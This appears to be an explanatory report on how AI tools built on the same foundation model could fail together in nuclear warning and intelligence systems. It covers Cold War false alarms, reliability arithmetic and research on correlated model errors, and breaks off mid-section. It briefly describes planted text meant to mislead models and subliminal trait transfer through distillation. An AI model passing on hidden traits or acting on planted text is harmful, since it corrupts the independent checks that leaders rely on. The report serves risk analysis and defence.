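# Common-mode failure from shared AI models in nuclear warning systems and between rival states

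## Nuclear warning, independent confirmation and foundation models

Nuclear-armed states run warning systems to tell their leaders whether an attack is under way. Because a wrong answer could start a nuclear war, the United States looks for agreement between sources that ought to fail for different reasons. What engineers call a common-mode failure can defeat this arrangement. In such a failure, one shared cause makes two or more components fail, so having several gives less protection than their number suggests.

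Artificial intelligence could be such a shared cause. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI tools to sort sensor data, assess rivals and prepare options, and many such tools derive from a small number of very large models. If tools derived from the same model make the same mistakes, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. No public record shows a failure of this sort in a nuclear warning system. The concern rests on theory, analogy, tests of AI models in other settings and public facts about military purchases.

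### From sensor to president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warning to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The American version, which grew piecemeal from the Arctic radar lines of the 1950s, is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that American NC3 comprises some 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

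*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two different ways to detect a ballistic missile. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of the exhaust while the engines burn. Later, as the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain can track it. The first missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Satellites joined them in the early 1970s and increased the warning time.

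Raw detections must be processed before they are useful to a president. A partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for American nuclear forces, sets out the procedure, though it may since have been replaced. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises it. Detection means picking a launch out of a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, radio interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the missile's location and direction whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States. Notification sends the result to the command centres, where staff correlate the reports by establishing whether a launch in the satellite data and a track in the radar data belong to the same event. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, then judges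 whether North America is under attack.

According to the instruction, operators can adjust the system's sensitivity, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Higher sensitivity means fewer missed attacks (real attacks that the system fails to report) but more false alarms (warnings of attacks that are not happening). Commanders in a regional war accept more false alarms in return for faster warning, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. The instruction leaves "little room for error" in warning that goes to the president.

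*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how many minutes each step of the decision would take during a Russian attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and prominent critic of prompt launch, reconstructed this timeline as an informed outsider.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume and transmits the data to the warning centres |
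| By 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the warning teams confirm the attack |
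| 10–17 | The president takes updates, consults and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity; the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

These figures give the president about seven minutes to decide. If radar confirmation comes as late as the figures allow, only two of those minutes remain. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority notes that missiles from submarines close to the American coast might arrive in half the time.

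The president does not have to use that window, because bombers can leave their bases and submarines would probably survive a first strike. Defenders of the prompt-launch option argue that no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, while critics point to the false alarms of the Cold War. Both sides would agree that an early decision depends heavily on the quality of the warning.

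### Why two kinds of sensor

The American safeguard, called dual phenomenology, is to confirm a missile attack with what the Congressional Research Service describes as "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites.

Solar glare can look like a launch to an infrared sensor, but it leaves no object in space for a radar to track. Radar software can mistake a satellite for a warhead, but an infrared sensor would not have detected a hot plume rising from a missile field a few minutes earlier. The two sensors should therefore have independent errors, meaning that an error by one does not change the chance that the other is wrong about the same event. A second infrared satellite helps to locate the missile by viewing the plume from another angle, but it would not provide the same independent check, because whatever looks like a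 plume to one satellite may well look like one to both.

The safeguard can also calm leaders. During Russia's false alarm of 1995, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the country's satellites reassured its leaders that no attack from the American missile fields was under way.

Accounts differ on how early the second sensor enters. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only once at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, the president is on the phone before the radars have detected anything. Saltini and colleagues are probably describing a confirmed alert, and Blair the first telephone call. But if Blair's order of events is right, for several minutes the president's advisers have only one physical source and their own sense of the situation.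 A warning satellite cannot show whether relations with Russia are at breaking point or whether its forces have been moving. Intelligence might, so the tools that produce it matter to warning even though they never detect a missile.

### Three families of tools

Three different jobs are easily lumped together as "AI in nuclear warning".

Tactical warning means determining within minutes, from sensor data, whether a missile is in flight. Strategic warning means determining over hours, days or longer, mostly from intelligence, whether a rival is preparing to attack. Command support means identifying the options and what each would lead to. The field has been organised around the distinction between tactical and strategic warning for most of its history, though a National Intelligence University (2024) monograph finds it insufficient in practice. Usage also varies, and Saltini and colleagues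 count missile detection as part of strategic warning.

Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are a poor fit for tactical warning. A warning system has to establish a physical fact quickly from measurements of heat, position and speed. Engineers can write rules for this or train a small dedicated program, and test the result against recorded launches. Existing systems work roughly this way. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning uses rule-based AI to identify launches and passes the results to human operators for validation. They add that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Language models are harder to predict, because in ordinary use they can give two different answers to the same question.

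Newer work on missile tracks is also narrow. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude.

Strategic warning, by contrast, draws on intercepted messages, diplomatic reporting, news, imagery and the written judgements of other analysts. Much of this material is in foreign languages, and there is far more of it than any staff can get through. Language models are good at handling such material, and a timescale of days leaves time to use them. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found no system in April 2025 that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they expected rapid change. One of the obstacles they name will remain whichever model is used, because the events are rare and there are few past cases on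 which to train or check a system.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose giving analysts a suite of models from government and industry so that they can compare the outputs. This protects against common-mode failure only if the models tend to be wrong on different occasions. The models would be trained on different types of data, for reasons of data handling, security and cost, but it is unclear whether that would be enough if they shared a base model.

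Language models also suit the parts of command support that involve writing, such as summarising a confused situation, drafting courses of action and explaining what might follow from each. Existing software already computes trajectories and impact points. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop". That policy addresses the risk of a machine launching on its own, but does much less to help a human who receives three concurring assessments without knowing that they share a source.

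The boundary between the families is weakest where software merges many feeds into one picture. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD's Pathfinder system already combines data from more than 300 sensors. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for AI that would join satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Merging feeds is useful, but it means that data from two sensors with separate physics can pass through one program before anyone looks at the result.

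Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Mishra and Reiner, writing the same month, describe AI already in use there. They seem to disagree with Shanahan over definitions, since the AI they describe is narrow and often based on decades-old ideas. Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear planning indirectly. An analyst might use a language model for a non-nuclear purpose, and its output might then influence a broader assessment that feeds into nuclear planning, sometimes with no record of where the output came from. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, similarly argue that because conventional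 and nuclear forces share satellites, command posts and delivery vehicles, AI on the conventional side can affect nuclear decisions without being installed in a nuclear system.

### One model, many products

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. Today's leading language models are foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the closely related term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, from writing text to operating a computer.

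Developers first train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on vast amounts of text and often images and sound. A language model mostly practises predicting the next word from the words so far. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. By the end of this stage, the numbers encode grammar, facts, habits of argument and many errors. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

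A contractor can adapt a foundation model by training it further on a few thousand specialised examples, writing standing instructions that set its role, connecting it to a library of classified documents, or linking it to other software. These methods can change a product's behaviour a great deal. They cost much less than the original training because they keep most of what it produced, so a gap or an unwanted behaviour from that training may survive into every product built on the model.

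Suppose one contractor sells an intelligence agency a tool for summarising intercepts, another sells a warning centre a tool for flagging unusual troop movements, and a third sells a command staff a tool for drafting options. The products have different names, interfaces and data, but all three could be built on the same model, and the officials who compare their outputs might not know it.

This is likely because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and requires specialised staff and computing power that few organisations can assemble. Almost every contractor will do better to adapt an existing model than to build one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These releases greatly increase the number of organisations that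 adapt models, but have much less effect on the number that train strong ones.

### Two claims

The first claim concerns a single state whose warning, intelligence and command tools share a model, or use models that make similar errors. The tools go wrong together, and a leader mistakes their agreement for confirmation. Finance offers a close analogy. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods. It warns that if all the agents run on one base model, correlated errors could turn "apparent diversification across 21 methods into a single hidden bet". It locates this risk in the layer where language models make judgements, because the underlying calculations do differ. A warning system with separate sensors but shared AI interpretation would have the same weakness. However, the paper is warning of a risk in its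 own design and reports no measured failure.

The other claim is that two hostile states, each relying on AI to interpret events, could draw the same or mirrored false conclusions about one event at about the same time, which is called simultaneous misreading. Several states now have or are building warning chains like the American one. China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, with ground radars to corroborate, according to Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of a Pentagon report.

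Proving the claim about one state would not prove it about rivals. An agency in Washington and a command staff in Nebraska may well buy from the same supplier, but the United States and China have different developers, languages and secret files, so whether their models still make the same mistakes has to be established separately. A government that holds an exercise also knows that it is one, whatever its software reports, so a shared error about exercises misleads only the other government until the first has to interpret the reaction. To cause escalation, the shared error must also make events look more threatening than they are. If both systems wrongly classed a real provocation as routine, the error would help keep the situation calm, at least for a while.

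A failure shared between rival states also doesn't require a failure shared between AI tools within one state. A state with only one AI tool has no second tool to fail alongside it, but it could still share a blind spot with its enemy.

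## What makes a failure common-mode, and what it does to confirmation

A nuclear power station keeps more than one emergency diesel generator to run its cooling pumps if the grid goes down, because any single generator might fail to start. A spare is useful only if whatever stops one generator is unlikely to stop the others. Reactor engineers have spent decades estimating how often that condition fails, and their methods carry over to warning systems fairly well.

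### The engineers' definition

Engineers have never agreed on how to word the definition. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, the term "means different things to different people". But most definitions set much the same conditions: people rely on two or more components to back each other up, a single cause makes more than one of them fail, and the failures come so close together that no backup is left when the system needs it.

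*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a defect in a program from the trigger that activates it. A defect can sit in a program for years and do no harm until a particular input triggers it. Two generators of the same design tend to wear out at different times, but two copies of a conventional program contain the same defect and will always fail together if they receive the triggering input in the same state.

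Components can fail together without being physically linked. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) simulated two diesel generators, each with the same type of brass fitting on an oil line, in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Vibration slowly cracks the fitting, and a careless repair that leaves it misaligned makes this worse. Neither generator can damage the other, but both vibrate and both depend on the same kind of maintenance. Repair quality affected the estimate of joint failure much more than the metal's properties did.

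The components also do not have to be copies to fail in the same way. Shorthill and colleagues recall that in 1990 several mathematics programs, including Maple and Mathematica, produced the same incorrect results, although different companies had developed them in different programming languages. Experiments with independently written software support the same conclusion.

Several other kinds of failure resemble common-mode failure. A single point of failure is a part that has no substitute, such as the only fuel tank for both generators. In a cascade, one component's failure causes the next, as when one generator trips and the other burns out carrying the whole load. A circuit breaker can stop a cascade, but not a single cause that reaches both generators separately. Unrelated faults can also coincide, as when one generator has a cracked oil line and the other a flat battery on the same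 night. Such coincidences are rare if each fault is rare, and designers allow for them when they add a spare.

A common-mode failure undermines confirmation when the shared cause leaves the equipment running but giving readings that are wrong but plausible. A power cut that blanks every screen in a command centre is also a common-mode failure, and during an attack it could be disastrous, but nobody would mistake blank screens for confirmation.

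### Three false alarms

The way the American warning system distributed its data in 1979 and 1980 explains most of what went wrong. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup in Maryland. The satellites, and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four. All other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts. A duty officer in Nebraska therefore had some displays that showed data directly from sensors and others that showed NORAD's conclusions.

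On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles on the way, then called again to say 2,200. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Many accounts say someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing the software on its computers when the simulated attack "inexplicably" crossed into the regular display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

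The structure of the failure is much clearer than its origin. NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed the same attack at the same time, but their displays had one source. The attack looked real because simulations are designed to look like attacks. The sensors were still separate, so officers could check the raw satellite data and the radar stations, and neither showed anything, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says officials dismissed the alarm after six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment. On Blair's timeline, officers would by then be telephoning the president. NORAD later set up a separate test site, at a cost of $16 million, to keep exercises off the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981),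 a report by Congress's audit office.

The false alarms of June 1980 began further downstream, in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD constantly sent these posts messages to check that the circuits were open. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within a quarter of an hour the same display had shown 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's had begun to show 200 submarine-launched ones. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter, in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that NORAD's own screen never showed the false data because it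 received its information by another route. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts' screens showed different attacks. In the false alarm of November 1979, only the absence of sensor data would have helped. The posts disagreed in 1980 because the chip inserted 2s at random. If it had inserted the same digit in the same place for every post, their screens would have matched.

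Whether a failure is common-mode depends on which components people are counting on to be separate. The chip was a single point of failure in the hardware, but it also produced a common-mode failure for an officer in Nebraska who wanted to compare screens with the Pentagon, because the same fault had corrupted both.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, is less impressed by the human response than the senators were. He reconstructed the events minute by minute on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The surviving documents conflict on some details, but by one official chronology, NORAD judged the data false at 2.40, and nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the alarm to a conference of senior officers. The senators explain the escalation as a way to close the incident, which Podvig finds far too generous. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce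 the fault, the false numbers came back and Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack but still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD did not know how the program had produced the assessment.

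The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 had a different structure. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered on the satellite's sensor as missile exhaust. Each new report seemed to confirm the one before, but all five came from the same kind of sensor in the same conditions, so together they were little stronger evidence than one report. The ground radars were separate and detected nothing, though they could not have detected a real missile until some minutes after launch. By then the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had judged the alarm false, apparently because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Podvig repeats this explanation but cautions that the full story is a bit more complicated. If it is broadly right, the independent check that first exposed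 the error was Petrov's idea of what an attack should look like, which sunlight could not affect.

Only some of the serious American alarms in this period came from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater list four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when an alarm led to a conference of senior officers. In one, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a launch, and in another, a Soviet training launch produced an unusual range of possible impact points. The exercise data and the chip caused the other two. In those cases the sensors worked properly, and the error arose between them and the people reading the screens. Dual phenomenology protects against such errors only if officers can still see what each sensor detected. AI tools that merge or interpret sensor data would go into this same part of the system.

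### What a small shared fraction does

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put numbers on all this. Let p be the chance that a source fails on a given occasion, and let b be the fraction of its failures that it shares with a second, equally reliable source. With probability bp the shared cause strikes and both fail. Each source also has failures of its own, with probability (1 − b)p, and these coincide only by chance. A radar in Greenland made an error of this private kind in 1960 when, as Gulf News recounts, it reported dozens of missiles as the moon rose over Norway. Adding the two routes to a joint failure gives:

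chance that both fail ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Two hypothetical sources each give a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when no attack is under way. If their errors are independent, b is zero and both give a false alarm on 1 in 1,000,000 such occasions. If they instead share a tenth of their false alarms, the first term becomes 1 in 10,000 and the second is negligible. Joint false alarms are then about a hundred times more frequent, even though nine-tenths of each source's errors are still independent.

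An "occasion" here is any event that the system has to evaluate. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, most of them apparently about heat sources that turned out to be harmless. At 2,000 occasions a year, the invented rates would produce a joint false alarm about once in 500 years if errors were independent, and about once in five years if a tenth of them were shared.

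More reliable sources do not remove the problem. If each source's false-alarm rate fell to 1 in 10,000, two independent sources would both give a false alarm 1 time in 100 million. If a tenth of the failures were shared, the joint rate would be about 1 in 100,000. Sharing would then raise the joint rate a thousandfold, up from a hundredfold in the earlier case. Shared failures cause most joint false alarms once b is larger than p, so the more reliable the individual sources are, the smaller the overlap that can undo the benefit of having two.

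Realistic values of b are hard to find. For emergency generators, Bui and colleagues use an industry figure of 0.0138 for a closely related quantity, the share of failure events that disable both machines in a pair. Their case study draws on a historical record of only 52 generator failures, and they point out that new reactor designs may have no record at all. Estimates for software rest more on judgement. Shorthill and colleagues score a group of programs on seven defences, including testing, safety training and how much the inputs differ, and convert the score into a multiplier that works roughly like b. The multiplier ranges from less than 0.001 for the best marks on every defence to about 0.76 for the worst. Similarity of inputs carries the most weight, which is a problem for warning tools that all have to interpret the same event.

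No public estimate of b exists for AI tools in nuclear warning, although researchers can measure how often language models get the same test questions wrong. The model that uses b also treats every shared failure as disabling all sources at once, so it cannot describe a cause that corrupts two sources out of three.

### How much two alarms prove

An alarm is strong evidence of an attack if it is much more likely during an attack than at other times. Suppose each of the invented sources detects a real attack 90% of the time. A single alarm is then 900 times more likely during an attack than otherwise (0.9 divided by 0.001), and two independent alarms are 810,000 times more likely (0.81 divided by 0.000001). If the sources share a tenth of their false alarms, the figure for two alarms drops to about 8,000. The second alarm then makes the evidence only about nine times stronger, instead of 900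 times.

How likely a leader should then think a real attack is depends on how likely one seemed beforehand. The table assumes an invented starting chance of 1 in 100,000 and independent detections in every row. At that starting chance, a single alarm would leave the chance of a real attack below 1%.

| Share of false alarms in common | Both give a false alarm | Strength of two alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
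|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 810,000 | 89% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 74,000 | 42% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 8,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,600 | 1.6% |

A leader who knew which row applied could discount the alarms accordingly. But one who assumes the sources are independent, when they share a tenth of their false alarms, will think an attack is very probably under way when it very probably isn't.

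In a severe crisis, the starting chance of an attack might be more like 1 in 100. After two alarms, the chance that the warning is false is then about 1 in 80 if a tenth of false alarms are shared and 1 in 8,000 if none are, though a real attack is more than 98% likely in both cases. In 1979, by contrast, tension was low, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits this with making officers sceptical from the beginning. If a leader's starting estimate comes from an intelligence tool with the same flaw as the warning tools, however, the leader will count one error twice.

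### Counting more than two sources

Analysts who have many sources often want to know how many independent ones they are worth. A common formula for this effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error (its mean squared size, if the estimates are right on average) by n. Correlation reduces that gain, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates that would reduce the variance equally. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

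This formula works if all the sources are equally reliable, every pair is equally correlated, and someone is averaging numerical estimates, such as the number of troops near a border. For rare yes-or-no alarms, it understates the effect of shared errors. In the worked example, the sources share a tenth of their false alarms, so the correlation between those false alarms is about 0.1. The formula then counts the two sources as 1.8 independent ones, even though joint false alarms are a hundred times more frequent than they would be if the sources were independent. About one and a third independent sources of the same quality would give the same joint false-alarm rate.

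### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

All of this applies to a state that acts only when both sources agree. A state could instead act on an alarm from either one. The table below compares the two rules for the same invented sources, assuming they share a tenth of their missed attacks as well as a tenth of their false alarms.

| Rule | Error | Independent errors | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
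| Both must agree | False alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Both must agree | Missed attack | 19% | 18% |
| Either is enough | False alarm | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 500 |
| Either is enough | Missed attack | 1% | 1.8% |

If a warning requires both sources to agree, shared false alarms are harmful because the second source repeats the error instead of blocking it. Shared misses do no harm under this rule and even help slightly, since a miss by either source is already enough to block the warning. If an alarm from either source is enough, shared misses are harmful because an attack that both sources miss goes unreported. Shared false alarms make little difference in this case, since one false alarm already triggers a response.

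In 1980, Strategic Air Command moved towards requiring confirmation before it alerted its bombers. Before June, its duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that afterwards he was, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data that came directly from the sensors. The senators thought the original alert was prudent, given how few minutes the bombers would have to escape. The new rule would have prevented the June scares, but it also meant that a sensor display wrongly showing nothing could keep the bombers on the ground.

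False alarms can also lead to missed attacks by making people distrust the warnings. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one, and the senators asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. A sensible state would probably use both rules, accepting either alarm for steps it can reverse, such as starting engines, and requiring both for steps it cannot. Shared misses could then keep it from taking precautions, and shared false alarms could lead it to launch.

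## What it means for two tools to share a model

Two AI tools can share anything from a power supply to almost all their components. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model, will more often all fail on the same cases. They measure this by dividing the all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every model in a group is wrong, by the rate expected if the errors were independent. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If both are actually wrong on 4%, the ratio is 4.

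Their own experiments only partly support the hypothesis, so it is better to ask separately, for each kind of sharing, what would fail together and whether anyone would notice.

### Shared weights

Two tools share a model most closely when they run on the same weights, the numbers set during training. Both then have the same gaps in knowledge, the same learned biases and much the same reaction to planted text (text that someone publishes to mislead). They may still look different, because each contractor adapts the model in its own way and language models generate text partly at random.

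These differences add less independence than one might expect. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had five older models review 742 books and compared their reviews with those of human readers. The models' reviews varied less in tone and tended to be positive even where readers had disagreed. Neither making the word choice more random nor telling the model to write as a particular person fixed this.

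Users would probably not notice that two tools shared weights unless the contractor told them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that when developers used AI, the choices they made themselves stayed diverse, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. Two warning products with the same weights might therefore differ wherever their contractors made a deliberate choice, and behave alike on questions that neither contractor had thought about.

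Two tools share a model more loosely when their contractors fine-tune (train further) the same base model. Fine-tuning can remove a gap or bias in the base model if the contractor's examples happen to cover it. How many of the other flaws remain depends on the method. In linear probing, the lightest method, the contractor freezes the base model and trains only a small layer on top. If the frozen model represents an exercise and a mobilisation identically, no layer on top can distinguish them. The two products would show different strengths in tests on each contractor's own examples. The errors they still share are more likely to concern events that neither contractor trained on, which could easily include a nuclear crisis.

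Bommasani and colleagues tried several of these methods on photographs of celebrities, training one classifier to spot earrings and another to spot necklaces. As they expected, probing produced more joint failure than fine-tuning the whole model. But pairs trained from scratch on only the celebrity photographs failed together most, even though they shared no foundation model. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of one narrow dataset, which a foundation model's broader training would have limited. If that is right, contractors who each train a small program on the same few recorded missile launches could make more similar errors than contractors who adapt one large model.

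In the language tests, a method that leaves 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged led to about as much joint failure as one that adjusts them all. The proportion of weights two models share is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they share.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied the problem from the perspective of insurers, who worry about many clients making claims at once. They considered three scenarios: one foundation model adapted to different tasks, different algorithms trained on the same data, and one algorithm given overlapping inputs. For the first, they fine-tuned eight image models and eight language models on four datasets each. A base model that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, though the correlation was weaker between sorting news and judging sentiment or emotion.

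This is weaker evidence of common-mode failure than it sounds, because the correlation is between average error rates. Two tools with the same strong base model could each be wrong on 5% of cases without being wrong on the same case.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can pass on errors even when the two have different names, sizes and developers. The student will learn some of the teacher's wrong answers, and it can also pick up traits that the answers do not mention. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, have it write lists of numbers, remove anything that might refer to owls, and train a student on the rest. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026),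 a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher inherits the teacher's traits even after such filtering.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the two models need to have in common. They counted the training runs in which a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with a clear transfer | Typical size of the transfer, in percentage points |
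|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible, but it is rarer and much weaker than between related ones. The experiments show that filtering a teacher's outputs does not always prevent a student from inheriting the teacher's traits, which matters for rival states if their developers distil each other's models. But the experiments used very small models and tested a fondness for bears rather than a false belief about missiles, so they do not show how often a student inherits a factual blind spot this way. A buyer would find it hard to tell whether a model had inherited one, since its name and documentation need not mention its teacher.

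### Shared text, inputs and hosts

Models with separate weights can still learn from much the same text, because every large developer draws on the public internet. They would then share the text's gaps, its popular misconceptions and its conventional wisdom about how rival states behave. Spiro (2026) suggests in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that overlapping text is one reason older models from three developers made highly correlated forecasting errors.

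Controlled experiments with simpler models also suggest that shared training data makes joint errors more likely, though how the models work matters too. Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit and census records. The models in some sets all trained on the same examples, while those in other sets each trained on a separate sample from the same source. With some exceptions, using the same examples led to more joint failure. Average accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a buyer who checked only accuracy could not have told which models shared training examples. Li and colleagues trained different algorithms on the same housing data and found that their errors were all positively correlated, most strongly between similar algorithms. On a set of photographs, however, some quite different algorithms had only weakly correlated errors.

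*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why a gap in shared data is hard to overcome. If a certain kind of event makes up a fraction p of all cases, a random dataset of n cases will contain none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an event that makes up 1 case in 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing it. Every model trained on that dataset may fail on the event, and training more models on the same data will not help. Increasing the dataset to 5,000 cases reduces the chance of missing the event to less than 1%. But no dataset contains a real nuclear missile attack, so collecting more of the usual records cannot fill that gap for anyone.

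Separate models can also fail together because they receive the same documents or the same prompt. Li and colleagues built eight versions of one housing-price model, each lacking a different input. The versions' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, most closely between versions that lacked only unimportant inputs. Similarly, giving each warning tool a few extra sources would add little independence if one dramatic cable dominated every assessment. A leading question can have the same effect. If two offices use a template that asks for signs of attack preparations, both tools will look for them. Users have a fair chance of noticing shared inputs if the tools list their sources and someone compares the lists.

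The loosest connection is a common host or update schedule. If two otherwise unrelated models run in one data centre, an outage stops both, and users notice at once. A bad update is harder to spot. A new version of the software that feeds documents to both models might start dropping messages in a certain format, and both tools would report that nothing was happening. Operators could catch this by running a fixed set of test cases after every update, but only if the set included a message in that format.

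### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Separate offices can each have good reason to choose the same model even when they would do better collectively with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed how this can happen in hiring. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Others, including Bommasani and colleagues, also apply the term to very similar algorithms.

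Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither knows the candidates' true value. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or buy a ranking from an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

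In the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. A larger factor means greater accuracy. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

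| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

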